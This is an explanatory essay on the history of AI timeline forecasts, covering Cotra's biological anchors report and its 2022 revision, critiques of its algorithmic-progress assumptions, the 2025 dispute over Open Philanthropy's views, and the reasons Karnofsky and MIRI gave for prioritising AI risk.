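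Barnett's new median for transformative AI was 2047, defined as the first year in which the world economy grows by more than 30%, or something equally significant. He gave no earlier median for comparison, and GPT-3's abilities were only one of his reasons. He had also built a forecasting model that gave 2037, come to expect larger training budgets, and cut his estimate of regulatory delay from 20 years to between 3 and 10. He gave some weight to almost everyone else's shortening timelines, after allowing for a bandwagon effect. One reader replied that his own median was already between 2032 and 2042, and that ChatGPT had made him more worried about the risk but hadn't changed his median.

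Daniel Kokotajlo, who had helped organise the LessWrong thread, also replied under Barnett's post. In 2021 he had published a year-by-year story of AI progress up to 2026, assuming that hardware would become ten times cheaper and algorithms ten times better between 2020 and 2025. In his reply he stood by both assumptions and predicted that by 2024 an AI system would be able to buy a USB stick online. He conceded that he had probably overestimated how quickly AI propaganda would change society. He wrote that if the world of 2026 looked more or less like his story, he would say that AGI was very near.

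## The biological anchors forecast of 2020 and its revision in 2022

Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, did most of the work on her forecast of transformative AI between May 2019 and July 2020. That work began three months after OpenAI announced GPT-2 and before it announced GPT-3, so GPT-3 didn't prompt the forecast. Cotra did use the scaling laws that OpenAI published a few months before GPT-3. She posted the draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*, on LessWrong in September 2020.

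Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, then asked when a developer could afford it. In a 2021 AXRP podcast interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defined transformative AI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. AGI could exist for some years before the economy grew that fast, so her dates are not directly comparable with forecasts of AGI.

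### The compute needed

Cotra used facts about biology to make six rough guesses, or "anchors". Three of them assume a neural network that does about as much calculation per second as a human brain. They differ in the "horizon", which is roughly how long the network has to work before it finds out how well it did. A language model finds out after every word, while a scientist may wait months to learn whether an experiment was a good idea. In simplified form:

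training compute = operations per second of work × seconds per example × number of examples

Suppose the network does 10^16 operations per second and needs 22 trillion examples, the median figure in Cotra's report. Training then takes about 7 × 10^30 operations if each example lasts 32 seconds, and about a thousand times as many if each lasts nine hours.

A reader quoted her median for each anchor in a LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025). The last column below is a simple calculation of how long developers would take to reach each median from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 operations if effective compute (compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) grew 3.6-fold every year.

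| Anchor | Assumption | Median compute, with 2020 algorithms | Years from GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Based on the calculation a human brain does while growing up | 10^28 | 8 |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of seconds to minutes | 10^31 | 14 |
| Genome | Network with as many weights as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 18 |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of hours to days | 3 × 10^34 | 20 |
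| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of up to years | 10^38 | 26 |
| Evolution | As much calculation as all animal brains have done since neurons evolved | 10^41 | 31 |

The evolution anchor requires ten trillion times as much compute as the lifetime anchor, but at this rate of growth that adds only 23 years. Very rough guesses about the compute required can therefore still produce a usable range of dates, and an error in the growth rate can distort the forecast more than an error in the anchors.

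### From compute to a date

The growth of effective compute depends on hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress. Cotra estimated that a dollar bought about 10^17 operations in 2020, and that this number would double every two and a half years. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, and spending to keep rising until the size of the economy limited it. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, but could reduce it by a total factor of only 100 to 100,000.

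In the simplest version of the calculation, a developer needs a trillion times (twelve orders of magnitude) more effective compute than GPT-3 used, and effective compute grows at a constant rate:

years = ln(10^12) / ln(yearly growth factor)

At 3.6-fold growth, this is 27.6/1.28, or about 22 years. At 10.7-fold growth it is 27.6/2.37, or about 12 years.

In her more elaborate model, Cotra gave each anchor a weight and a wide probability distribution, combined them, and calculated the probability that a developer could afford enough compute in each future year. *Biological Anchors*, the blogger Scott Alexander's explainer of the report, gives her results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The median is later than the simple calculation's 2042 partly because spending can't keep growing quickly for decades.

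These figures are for when someone could afford to train such a system, and building it might take longer. Cotra's overall view, which also drew on other approaches, was similar, with a probability of about 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

### The revision of August 2022

Two years later, Cotra published new estimates.

| Probability of transformative AI | Date given in 2020 | Date given in August 2022 |
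|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 2032 | About 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 50% | About 2050 | About 2040 |
| 60% | About 2064 | 2050 |

Cotra's probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, and her median date went from 30 years away to 18. She said the revision reflected a collection of gradual changes in her view rather than any sharp one. She listed seven reasons for expecting transformative AI sooner, roughly in order of importance, and those about new AI results came fifth and sixth.

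The first was a lower bar. In 2020 Cotra had pictured a system that could do almost anything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought a system that could automate most machine learning research would be enough, because it would soon help to build the rest. If researchers would otherwise need ten more years to create an AI scientist, they would need only one after getting AI that made their field progress ten times faster. She hadn't formally changed her definition, which concerns AI's effect on the world, but the system she was now forecasting was less capable and so likely to arrive earlier.

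Several of her other reasons were changes to the model:

- Horizon: an AI that automates machine learning research might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, so training on long examples seemed less necessary. She also gave explicit weight to simply scaling up a language model to about the size of a brain, with examples of about one second instead of an average of 32. That cuts the compute by a factor of about 30, which is worth almost three years at 3.6-fold growth.
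- Investment: she had extended past trends in spending and research. She now allowed for profitable AI products to attract more investment, and for AI to speed up research before it became transformative.
- Hardware: she had underestimated how much compute a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. Correcting this is worth a little under two years, and it would have been just as correct in 2020.

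The new AI results were less important to her. Deep learning had continued to improve with scale, but she had already assigned an 80% probability to the view that scaling it up would eventually work, so this made her only modestly more confident. Progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters predicted, but she was unsure how much weight to give that.

Other evidence suggested a later date. Companies were making less commercial use of language models than Cotra had expected, and DeepMind's Chinchilla results implied that a network of a given size needs more training data than she had assumed. Some readers found it strange that a cheaper way to train models should make AI seem further away, which happens only if the size of the network is fixed in advance, as in Cotra's model. A forecast based on the cost of reaching a given level of performance would have moved earlier.

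### What the likelihood ratio measures

Cotra calculated that her odds of transformative AI by 2036 had roughly tripled:

(0.35 / 0.65) / (0.15 / 0.85) = 0.538 / 0.176 = 3.05

The arithmetic is right, but the ratio doesn't measure how strong the evidence from those two years of AI results was. Cotra meant it to cover both what she had observed and what she had concluded from further thought. If the lower bar and the changes to the model alone had raised her probability from, say, 15% to 27%, the new results would account for a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5. To the extent that she was now forecasting a less capable system, the two probabilities are also for slightly different events, so 3.05 isn't strictly a likelihood ratio.

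Cotra's odds for 2050 rose by a factor of only 1.5, so the revision mostly brought forward a development she had already considered about as likely as not by mid-century. Some readers thought she had brought it too far forward. Her figures implied a chance of almost 4% a year from 2036 to 2040, but only 1% a year in the 2040s. She replied that companies could raise spending on training quickly while it was low, but not once it reached tens of billions of dollars. She agreed that her figures might change with more thought, and that 10% by 2026 looked a bit high.

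She also mentioned social pressures in both directions. A large revision would make her earlier view look less reasonable, which was an incentive to revise too little. But most of her friends had short timelines, and for two years people had constantly told her that hers were too long and rarely that they were too short.

The revision had little effect on funding. Cotra wrote that in theory it was a reason to move money to AI from areas such as biological risk, but Open Philanthropy already wanted to spend more on AI and was short of people to find and assess grants. She expected to change her own behaviour mainly by expressing more urgency when recruiting people.

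### The error in algorithmic progress

Alexander returned to the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026). He thinks Cotra was right that compute would drive progress and that researchers could measure improvements in algorithms as a multiple of compute, but her median was about twenty years too late. He relies on John Crox's 2025 assessment of a related model by Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy. Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox compared the assumptions in these models with data from the research group Epoch AI for 2020 to 2025 and with companies' plans.

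Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and hardware prices, which was harder than it now looks. In 2022, a group of superforecasters expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, according to a commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*. Cotra and Davidson left out the trend towards longer training runs, but their largest error was in algorithmic progress. They assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch AI's figure is about 200%, or a threefold gain.

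The simple twelve-orders-of-magnitude calculation shows how much each error matters. In the first row, growth in compute is total growth divided by the algorithmic gain.

| Assumptions | Compute, yearly growth | Algorithms, yearly growth | Total | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra and Davidson | 2.8× | 1.3× | 3.6× | 22 |
| With Epoch AI's figure for compute only | 3.6× | 1.3× | 4.7× | 18 |
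| With Epoch AI's figure for algorithms only | 2.8× | 3.0× | 8.3× | 13 |
| With both | 3.6× | 3.0× | 10.7× | 12 |

Cotra also limited total algorithmic progress, allowing only a thousandfold gain for the medium-horizon anchor. At a threefold gain a year, algorithms would reach that limit in a little over six years, and growing compute would have to supply the other nine orders of magnitude. The limit would therefore lengthen the total time from 12 years to 16.

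When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, its forecast date for AGI moved to 2030. Alexander notes that this matches current expectations, but AGI has not arrived, so he is comparing one forecast with others. The 2030 date also depends on the acceleration that Davidson added, so Cotra's own model would not have produced it even with better inputs.

### Whether better evidence existed in 2020

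Cotra took her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly from a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 until each was as accurate as AlexNet, and measured the compute this took. The 2019 classifier needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months.

That is a gain of about 1.7-fold a year, already well above the 1.3-fold that Cotra and Davidson assumed. Cotra had deliberately chosen a slower rate. She reasoned that many researchers work directly on image classification, which has a clear score, while nobody could yet train a transformative system and measure improvements to it. Such a system might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. If she had used the study's rate unchanged, the 22 years in the simple calculation would have fallen to 18. So her adjustment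 explains some of the error, but more of it came from relying on image classifiers. According to Alexander, later research found that algorithmic progress can look ten times faster or slower depending on the task. It also found that progress is slow on easy tasks, which matching AlexNet had become, because researchers have already found most of the improvements.

Hernandez and Brown also reported faster gains for some reinforcement learning systems and some transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3. These systems were closer to what Cotra was forecasting. They also found that the running time of software for a standard set of optimisation problems had halved every 13 months on fixed hardware. Paul Christiano read an older study of six fields as showing halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra's halving time of two to three and a half years was therefore longer than most of the evidence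 she cited suggested, though no one had yet measured the rate directly for large language models.

She acknowledged that this part was weak. Of the model's four main components, she had "spent the least time" on this one, and she expected many readers to change her assumptions. The critic nostalgebraist quoted this admission and complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things. His main objection was that her dates depended on hardware continuing to get cheaper. Alexander thinks this turned out not to matter much, but nostalgebraist identified the real problem in a side remark about algorithms.

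Cotra could also have handled her uncertainty better without new data. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, who later worked at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, suggested that algorithms were improving faster than she had assumed, and criticised her for using a single value for this rate instead of a range. If she had given some probability to algorithmic efficiency doubling or tripling every year, her median might have moved only a little, but she would have given much more weight to early dates. She didn't raise her estimate of the past rate in her 2022 revision, even though a reader asked her about newer data that suggested efficiency was doubling every year.

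### Yudkowsky's objections of 2021

Yudkowsky made a more basic objection in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He thought the amount of computation in a brain, or in all of evolution, is almost no guide to how much an AI needs, because engineers and evolution solve problems in completely different ways. He also expected new methods that no steady rate of algorithmic progress could represent. Alexander compares this to the aeroplane, which people couldn't build in 1900 but could in 1920. Yudkowsky added that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. He didn't give a median of his own, but said that if he had to name a direction for Cotra's error, her timelines were too long.

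The best answer to his first point came from a researcher who defended the report on LessWrong in 2025. He argued that similar comparisons between natural and artificial designs seem to work roughly in a few cases where people already know the answer. But he called the support for this "very small and fragile", and wanted more examples and a theory of why the comparison should hold. He still thought the comparison was better than every other available method, including intuition.

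The forecast depended heavily on its inputs. Daniel Kokotajlo changed the values he disagreed with in Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky replied that if the same model can produce either 2030 or 2050, people are choosing inputs to match their intuitions. Kokotajlo accepted that this often happens, but said that working with the model had changed his own intuitions.

In Alexander's judgement, the new methods Yudkowsky expected had not appeared by 2026. The largest change he identifies is letting models do more calculation before they answer, a technique from around 2024, and he doesn't think it invalidated the framework. But Yudkowsky had argued that AI would come before the 2050s either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because something replaced it, and Alexander thinks the first is happening. Forecasters have since kept effective compute but replaced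 the biological comparisons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), for example, explains how the forecasting group AI Futures estimates the compute needed to automate programming from the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete.

### The dispute of December 2025

Yudkowsky (2025) then broadened his criticism in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, claiming that the funder Open Philanthropy and much of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, had badly reasoned timelines and underestimated the risk. He said these beliefs had controlled funding and displaced better ones. His examples were Cotra's 30-year median and a report in which Joe Carlsmith put the risk from power-seeking AI at about 5%. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him that these reports represented the organisation's view and would affect MIRI's chances of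 funding.

He posted this on both LessWrong and the EA Forum and asked for evidence to the contrary, specifically that people who expected AI sooner, or thought it more dangerous, had controlled substantial funding before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He would not count tolerance of dissent within the organisation as such evidence.

The replies mostly support Yudkowsky on the median. The researcher who defended the biological comparison, who had also had some inside knowledge of Open Philanthropy, agreed that around 2020 its view was something like a 30-year median and a 10% chance of catastrophe. A LessWrong commenter said he oversaw the organisation's AI work from 2016 to 2022, which identifies him as Holden Karnofsky, who led it for years. He said his median in 2021 was 2060, ten years later than Cotra's. This fits Yudkowsky's recollection that the leaders who disagreed with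 her mostly expected AI later.

Cotra had labelled her draft a work in progress that did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view, and she gave real weight to early dates. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more, and said he could sympathise with someone who put it at 40% or 50%. He thought even 10% justified urgent action. He said that between 2016 and 2022 he had spent a lot of time on what Open Philanthropy should do if only ten, five or three years were left. Another commenter, probably Buck Shlegeris of the safety research group Redwood Research, thought most of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety was aimed at futures with shorter timelines and greater danger than the figures Yudkowsky attacked. As evidence, he cited Karnofsky's 2016 statement that an important reason for prioritising AI was a chance of at least 10% that transformative AI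 would arrive within twenty years.

This is a good answer to the claim that the 30-year median directed the money. A funder can reasonably focus on an unlikely early arrival because its grants would matter most then. But it doesn't show that anyone with a short median controlled grants, which is what Yudkowsky had asked to see. Yudkowsky also thought that a funder who calls disaster distant and unlikely will get unhelpful papers from researchers who know where their money comes from. The researcher with inside knowledge replied that when he worked at a group funded by Open Philanthropy, its staff had refused to tell him their views because they didn't want grantees to adopt them. That is evidence against deliberate pressure, but researchers could still read Cotra's report and infer what the funder thought.

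Nobody in either discussion checked which grants a shorter timeline would have changed. Karnofsky argued that following people with shorter timelines would often have made things worse, because they wanted more money for alignment research and less work on policy. He was defending his own decisions, but he named a specific choice that people could examine.

The replies on the EA Forum most seriously undermined Yudkowsky's claim about effective altruists in Oxford. In 2017, Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, had asked colleagues there other than Bostrom to draw their probability distributions for when AGI would arrive, without seeing each other's. Their median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, so the group's median was 2034. Eight people are a small sample, but Ord was reading from curves they drew at the time. The philosopher William MacAskill, another Oxford effective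 altruist, said his own timelines had been too long. He remembered a "Great AI Timelines Scare" in 2017, which began mainly when two or so leading safety researchers argued for five-year timelines, though AlphaGo and AlphaZero had also frightened people. He thought people close to Open Philanthropy generally had shorter timelines than those in Cotra's report.

One commenter on LessWrong recalled a private talk in 2018 at which people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but asked for secrecy, because they feared others would conclude that AI was important to build but not that it was dangerous. If this account is accurate, outsiders such as Yudkowsky had reason to think that people around Open Philanthropy expected AI later than some of them did.

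Owen Cotton-Barratt, another Oxford researcher, saw the reports as sincere attempts to expose reasoning to criticism, and valued them even where he disagreed. Yudkowsky accepted that the people involved were sincere, but thought they had ended up with beliefs that suited their funders and friends because they didn't realise how hard that is to avoid.

It is still unclear whether Cotra's estimates are proving less accurate than her critics'. A commenter on LessWrong noted that Yudkowsky had made an even-odds bet in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by 2030, and had joked in December 2022 that children conceived then might have "a fair chance" of reaching kindergarten. The commenter took these to imply a median of 2028 to 2030, and thought Cotra would be closer if AI capable of replacing humanity arrived after 2037. He put the chance of an earlier arrival at 55%, which favored Yudkowsky only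 slightly. Yudkowsky replied that admitting ignorance is better than publishing wrong numbers. The bet and the joke are weak evidence of Yudkowsky's median, but the commenter thought Yudkowsky had still implied a forecast by attacking 2050 so much harder than very early dates.

Cotra's definition makes it even harder to call her median a failure. On the EA Forum, Matthew Barnett pointed out that it requires the world economy to grow by 20% to 30% a year. He considered 2050 a reasonable median for reaching that growth rate, and his own was around 2045.

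## The reasons Open Philanthropy gave for prioritising AI

Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority in 2016, four years before Cotra posted her report, so her forecast can't explain the decision. Holden Karnofsky, who led the organisation, published his reasons that year in unusual detail. The fullest account is *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, a personal document from September. In a shorter version for the organisation's blog, *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* (2016), he called his change from sceptic to advocate "a major factor" in its decision to work on AI.

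Open Philanthropy deliberately gives its leaders' personal judgement a lot of weight, so one person's reasons matter more there than at an organisation that decides by committee. But Cari Tuna also helped choose causes, and Karnofsky doesn't explain how she reached her view.

### Scepticism until 2012

Karnofsky first heard about AI risk in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell. He accepted that very powerful AI was possible and wouldn't automatically share human values. In a post on GiveWell's blog (GiveWell, 2010), he saw "enormous risks and upsides" in AI but didn't think MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, was a strong opportunity for donors.

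His doubts came mainly from the lack of expert support. He assumed that such an important topic would have a community of qualified people, and that if they ignored MIRI, they probably had good counterarguments they hadn't bothered to publish. He also thought MIRI's staff overestimated themselves, since they seemed to believe they might build AGI on their own, well ahead of everyone else.

Karnofsky set out his objections in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* in 2012. One objection distinguished tools from agents, which was his best guess at the missing counterargument. A tool works out the options and leaves the decision to a person, while an agent acts on its own conclusions in pursuit of a goal. His example of a tool, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans routes much better than he can but isn't trying to maximise anything.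 If developers could build advanced AI as a tool and see how it reached its recommendations, there would be less reason to fear an AI that pursued the wrong goal. Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones MIRI hadn't clearly answered in writing.

### The search for expert counterarguments

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on machine learning. He got the impression that most of their colleagues had no specific reasons to dismiss MIRI's concerns, but were uninterested in them or afraid of looking unserious. In early 2014 GiveWell interviewed three senior computer scientists, including Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook. That June Karnofsky wrote that researchers' inaction probably didn't come from justified confidence, and that if he was right, he hoped to make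 AI a priority.

Karnofsky's self-described "most dramatic update" came from the reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He had skimmed the book before publication and thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, though clearer. He would have confidently predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack it. Instead it got a great deal of positive attention, and Russell agreed that there was a "value alignment problem". Karnofsky found the published criticisms of the book unconvincing, and he saw no AI researcher make his own argument about tool AI. Friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

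This was reasonable evidence against his earlier view. A widely read book gave experts a good reason to publish their counterarguments, so the lack of strong ones suggested that they had never thought much about the problem. But this inference depends on Karnofsky's own assessment of the criticisms, and for years he had felt unqualified to judge such arguments. By early 2015 he had concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, so he had no obvious experts to defer to.

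Open Philanthropy paused its investigation when it heard about FLI's January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, and sent two representatives. In a post that March, Open Philanthropy called the conference "a major update". It thought FLI's open letter showed that people with a wide range of relevant expertise saw real risks worth researching in advance. The letter and reports from the conference convinced Karnofsky that experts had no strong hidden counterarguments, though he didn't read the letter as an endorsement of Bostrom's arguments.

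Later that year Open Philanthropy admitted that it didn't know how many of the signatories were worried about losing control of advanced AI. It saw reason for concern if they were worried, but also if they had signed without thinking about the question, because then the people best placed to study the problem were apparently not doing so. Treating both readings of the letter as reasons for concern can be consistent with the conservation of expected evidence, because researchers could instead have refused to sign and explained why the risk wasn't real, which should have made Open Philanthropy less concerned.

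The March 2015 post confirms that the conference mattered to the organisation at the time. It gives less evidence about the book, which it mentions only as a source of arguments that staff wanted experts to assess. In 2016, Karnofsky ranked the book's reception above the conference, but by then he already knew what he had concluded.

He also gave two reasons that had little to do with AI research. MIRI had become better run, and he had come to trust the effective altruism community more, which made him more willing to believe arguments it took seriously. That trust isn't independent evidence, because it came partly from the community having noticed AI risk early.

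### Deep learning and the tool argument

In Karnofsky's account of why he came to take AI risk seriously, deep learning comes after the book and the conference, and it mainly weakened his tool argument. He had expected people to generally understand how an advanced program reached its answers, but the millions of learned weights in a neural network make this very hard. He had also expected tools to be easier to build than agents. Reinforcement learning suggested the opposite, since a program trained to act for reward is naturally an agent.

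Karnofsky had known he might be wrong on both points but thought it unlikely. He says "seeing the excitement" around these methods changed his mind, but doesn't name a particular result. He still thought tools had some potential.

This revision was about how dangerous advanced AI would be, and he could have made it without changing his timeline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone sees a 10% chance of transformative AI arriving within 20 years and a 20% chance that developers would build it as an agent they don't understand. The probability of such an agent within 20 years is 2%. If the 20% rises to 60%, that probability triples to 6%, even though the person's timeline hasn't changed.

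### The conversations of 2015

Karnofsky says he also "significantly changed" his mind during 2015 about how soon transformative AI might come. He doesn't say what dates he expected before and after, so the size of the change is unknown. The best record of what he was hearing at the time is Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt*, notes from two discussions in March and April 2015. Amodei worked on speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu, Steinhardt was a doctoral student at Stanford, and Olah studied neural networks and had worked at Google.

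The three told him that with enough data and computing power, neural networks could now do many tasks that people had expected to be extremely difficult. They credited the AlexNet paper with starting much of the excitement, and also cited DeepMind's Atari system. They expected or hoped for progress in translation, speech recognition, dialogue and self-driving cars, among many other things, over the next five years or so. They thought that automating most manufacturing faced no deep algorithmic obstacle, though each application would be a very hard engineering problem.

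The notes also describe what didn't work. Robots were bad at picking up objects and usually couldn't get up after a fall. Researchers understood little outside supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labelled with the right answers. The notes show that Karnofsky knew about the early milestones by April 2015 and had heard them presented as parts of one broad advance. They give no date for AGI or transformative AI, and they don't show what he concluded about timelines.

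Speech recognition, one of their examples, improved quickly. In the spring, Amodei described the goal as transcribing speech better than a person could. By the end of the year, the system Deep Speech 2 had beaten trained people on three of four sets of recordings. Karnofsky doesn't say this affected his timeline, but it happened during the months when he says he revised it.

### The estimate of May 2016

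In Open Philanthropy's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (May 2016), Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at at least 10%. He considered this estimate moderately robust, and was highly confident that a thorough investigation would give a probability of at least 1%.

His definition was broad. AI would probably count as transformative if it could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that transformed the world, or do most existing jobs at about the cost of a human worker. AI-based surveillance or weapons could also count if they had a comparable effect on history. Since any one of these would be enough, a 10% chance of transformative AI is a weaker claim than a 10% chance of a machine that can do most human professions. The 10% is also a minimum for one date, so it doesn't conflict with the median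 of 2060 that he says he held in 2021.

He looked first at surveys. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median and mean dates the most cited researchers gave for a 10% chance of HLMI both fell within his 20-year window. But he thought most respondents had answered off the cuff. He shared the worry about selection bias and added that respondents might have overlooked how fast the field was growing, which would make their dates too late.

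Muehlhauser, who had joined Open Philanthropy in 2015, reviewed attempts to predict when affordable computers would match the brain's processing power and found estimates ranging from "already" to 2087. He put little weight on them, partly because most AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck. His own 70% interval for HLMI was 10 to 120 years, which is compatible with Karnofsky's estimate but provides little support for it.

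Karnofsky relied most on his discussions with Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt. The underlying question was whether AI would need very many specialised insights or only a few general ones. The three advisers, later joined by three other early-career researchers, listed "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people can do and machines couldn't. The list didn't look especially long, many of the problems seemed likely to have overlapping solutions, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. Karnofsky saw a real possibility that deep learning plus one to three comparable breakthroughs would be enough. The group's subjective estimates together suggested a probability of at least 10%.

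To show that a few general methods might go a long way, he included a list of recent progress by Daniel Dewey, a researcher who had become Open Philanthropy's AI specialist:

- Vision: programs had overtaken a trained person on the ImageNet test by 2015.
- Speech: on a standard set of telephone conversations, the error rate fell from about 24% to 16% in 2011, when researchers switched to deep networks, and to about 8% by 2015.
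- Go: AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui and Lee Sedol.
- Wider use of deep learning: besides the Atari games, researchers were applying it to translation, image description and question answering, though often not at a human level.

Dewey chose these examples based on how much the advisers thought they had impressed academic AI researchers. He left out self-driving cars and the quiz-playing program Watson, which might impress the public more. The post calls it "debatable" whether AlphaGo's result should have surprised anyone, given the investment and hardware behind it. Karnofsky's argument didn't depend on the result being surprising, because he used it mainly to show another task on which deep learning had helped a program beat top human players.

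The estimate is hard for outsiders to check. Karnofsky described the three advisers as close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, and acknowledged that they were junior and not a representative sample. Amodei was partly judging progress in his own speciality. The list of open problems was unpublished, and Karnofsky didn't expect readers to find the argument very convincing unless they had similar conversations themselves. In a companion post, Open Philanthropy listed the danger of an "echo chamber" among its reservations.

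He did try to find critics. In early 2016 he and his colleagues asked to talk with 35 AI researchers outside their circle, and 25 agreed. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, and became slightly more positive about the cause. But a few well-known researchers who were probably sceptical declined to talk, much as critics had stayed away from Müller and Bostrom's survey. Most of those who did talk hadn't spent much time on the question.

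To his credit, he said what would have changed his mind. He would have given a much lower probability if the advisers had found more open problems, or more varied ones, or if their own estimates had been lower. He compared AI with meat grown from stem cells. He gave such meat at most a 5% chance of competing with ordinary meat within 20 years, because people could already name several difficult steps on the way.

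When Muehlhauser persuaded people to change part of their reasoning about timelines, their overall estimate rarely moved. He suspected that the parts they had discussed weren't what produced the estimate, and thought this might be true of his own forecasts too. Karnofsky may likewise have listed his reasons honestly without knowing how much each had contributed.

### How much the estimate mattered

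Karnofsky said that without the 10% estimate, AI would "probably still be a focus area", but that the estimate was an important reason for ranking it as highly as he planned to. This suggests that the timeline affected how much effort AI received more than whether Open Philanthropy worked on it at all, although he was guessing about a situation that never arose.

A shorter timeline also made the work look more useful. His biggest reservation had long been tractability. He had thought that transformative AI would be built with such different methods that early safety research would be irrelevant. This worried him less if transformative AI might arrive within 20 years. His conversations about technical problems had separately persuaded him that some research was worth doing immediately, however long transformative AI took. He chose a 20-year period because philanthropy often takes a long time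 to produce results, especially when a funder is trying to build up a new field.

The higher priority mostly meant more staff time. In *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, Karnofsky assigned Dewey to AI full-time and said that he and his colleague Nick Beckstead would each spend significant time on it too. He expected this to slow Open Philanthropy's search for other causes. He aimed to recommend at least $10 million each for biosecurity, criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare in the following year. He set no such target for AI, where he was short of grants that were ready to fund, so the change could easily be missed in that year's spending.

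### Whether AlphaGo triggered the decision

The earlier record shows that AlphaGo's victories did not trigger Open Philanthropy's decision to prioritise AI, although the announcement came within months of them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2014 | Karnofsky writes that he hopes to make AI a priority if his guess about researchers' inaction is right |
| March 2015 | Open Philanthropy calls AI "highly important and worthy of investment", but ranks biosecurity first |
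| August 2015 | It publishes a report on AI risk that calls the date of HLMI "highly uncertain" |
| By 17 September 2015 | It has recommended about $1.2 million for FLI's research grants and raised AI's priority |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo beats Fan Hui |
| 27 January 2016 | DeepMind announces the result |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| May 2016 | Karnofsky publishes the 10% estimate and the case for making AI a major priority |

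The September 2015 entry comes from GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (2015), published before AlphaGo played Fan Hui. By then Open Philanthropy had also begun working with a contractor to study the field, with a view to hiring them permanently. The update gives practical reasons for these steps and doesn't mention a shorter timeline. Elon Musk had given FLI $10 million for research on AI risk, and staff first wondered whether this left anything useful for them to fund. They then decided that FLI's programme deserved more money, and that interest in the field was growing fast enough to need a full-time specialist.

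Open Philanthropy therefore first published a shorter timeline as a reason in 2016, after it had already raised AI's priority once. A shorter timeline may have influenced Karnofsky privately before September 2015, since he dates his change of mind to that year, but the reasons published at the time don't confirm it.

AlphaGo could still have affected Open Philanthropy's last step, when AI went from a priority cause with one contractor to a major commitment of senior staff time. Karnofsky based that decision on investigations "over the last few months", a period that probably included at least one of the matches. However, he listed AlphaGo as one example among several and questioned whether it was surprising, which would be odd if it had been decisive. An estimate from late 2015 would help show how much it contributed, but Karnofsky's 2016 accounts include no earlier probability to compare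 with the 10%.

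## The reasons MIRI and other research groups gave

Open Philanthropy cited AlphaGo as one of several examples of progress. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* listed AlphaGo among MIRI's reasons for expecting AGI sooner, then described how shorter timelines were changing its work. MIRI published it in about April 2017, after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol but before it beat Ke Jie and before DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero.

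### The four reasons of 2017

MIRI wrote that its senior staff had reassessed how far off AGI was and now thought shorter timelines more likely than before. It gave four pieces of evidence and called the list "far from exhaustive":

- AI research was becoming more visibly exciting and better funded, so more talented people would probably go into it.
- Scholars were paying more attention to AGI, which was now the stated goal of leading groups such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's AI laboratory.
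- Research groups associated with AGI were showing much clearer signs of profitability.
- Successes like AlphaGo indicated that it was easier to outperform top humans in domains like Go, without new conceptual breakthroughs, than people might have expected.

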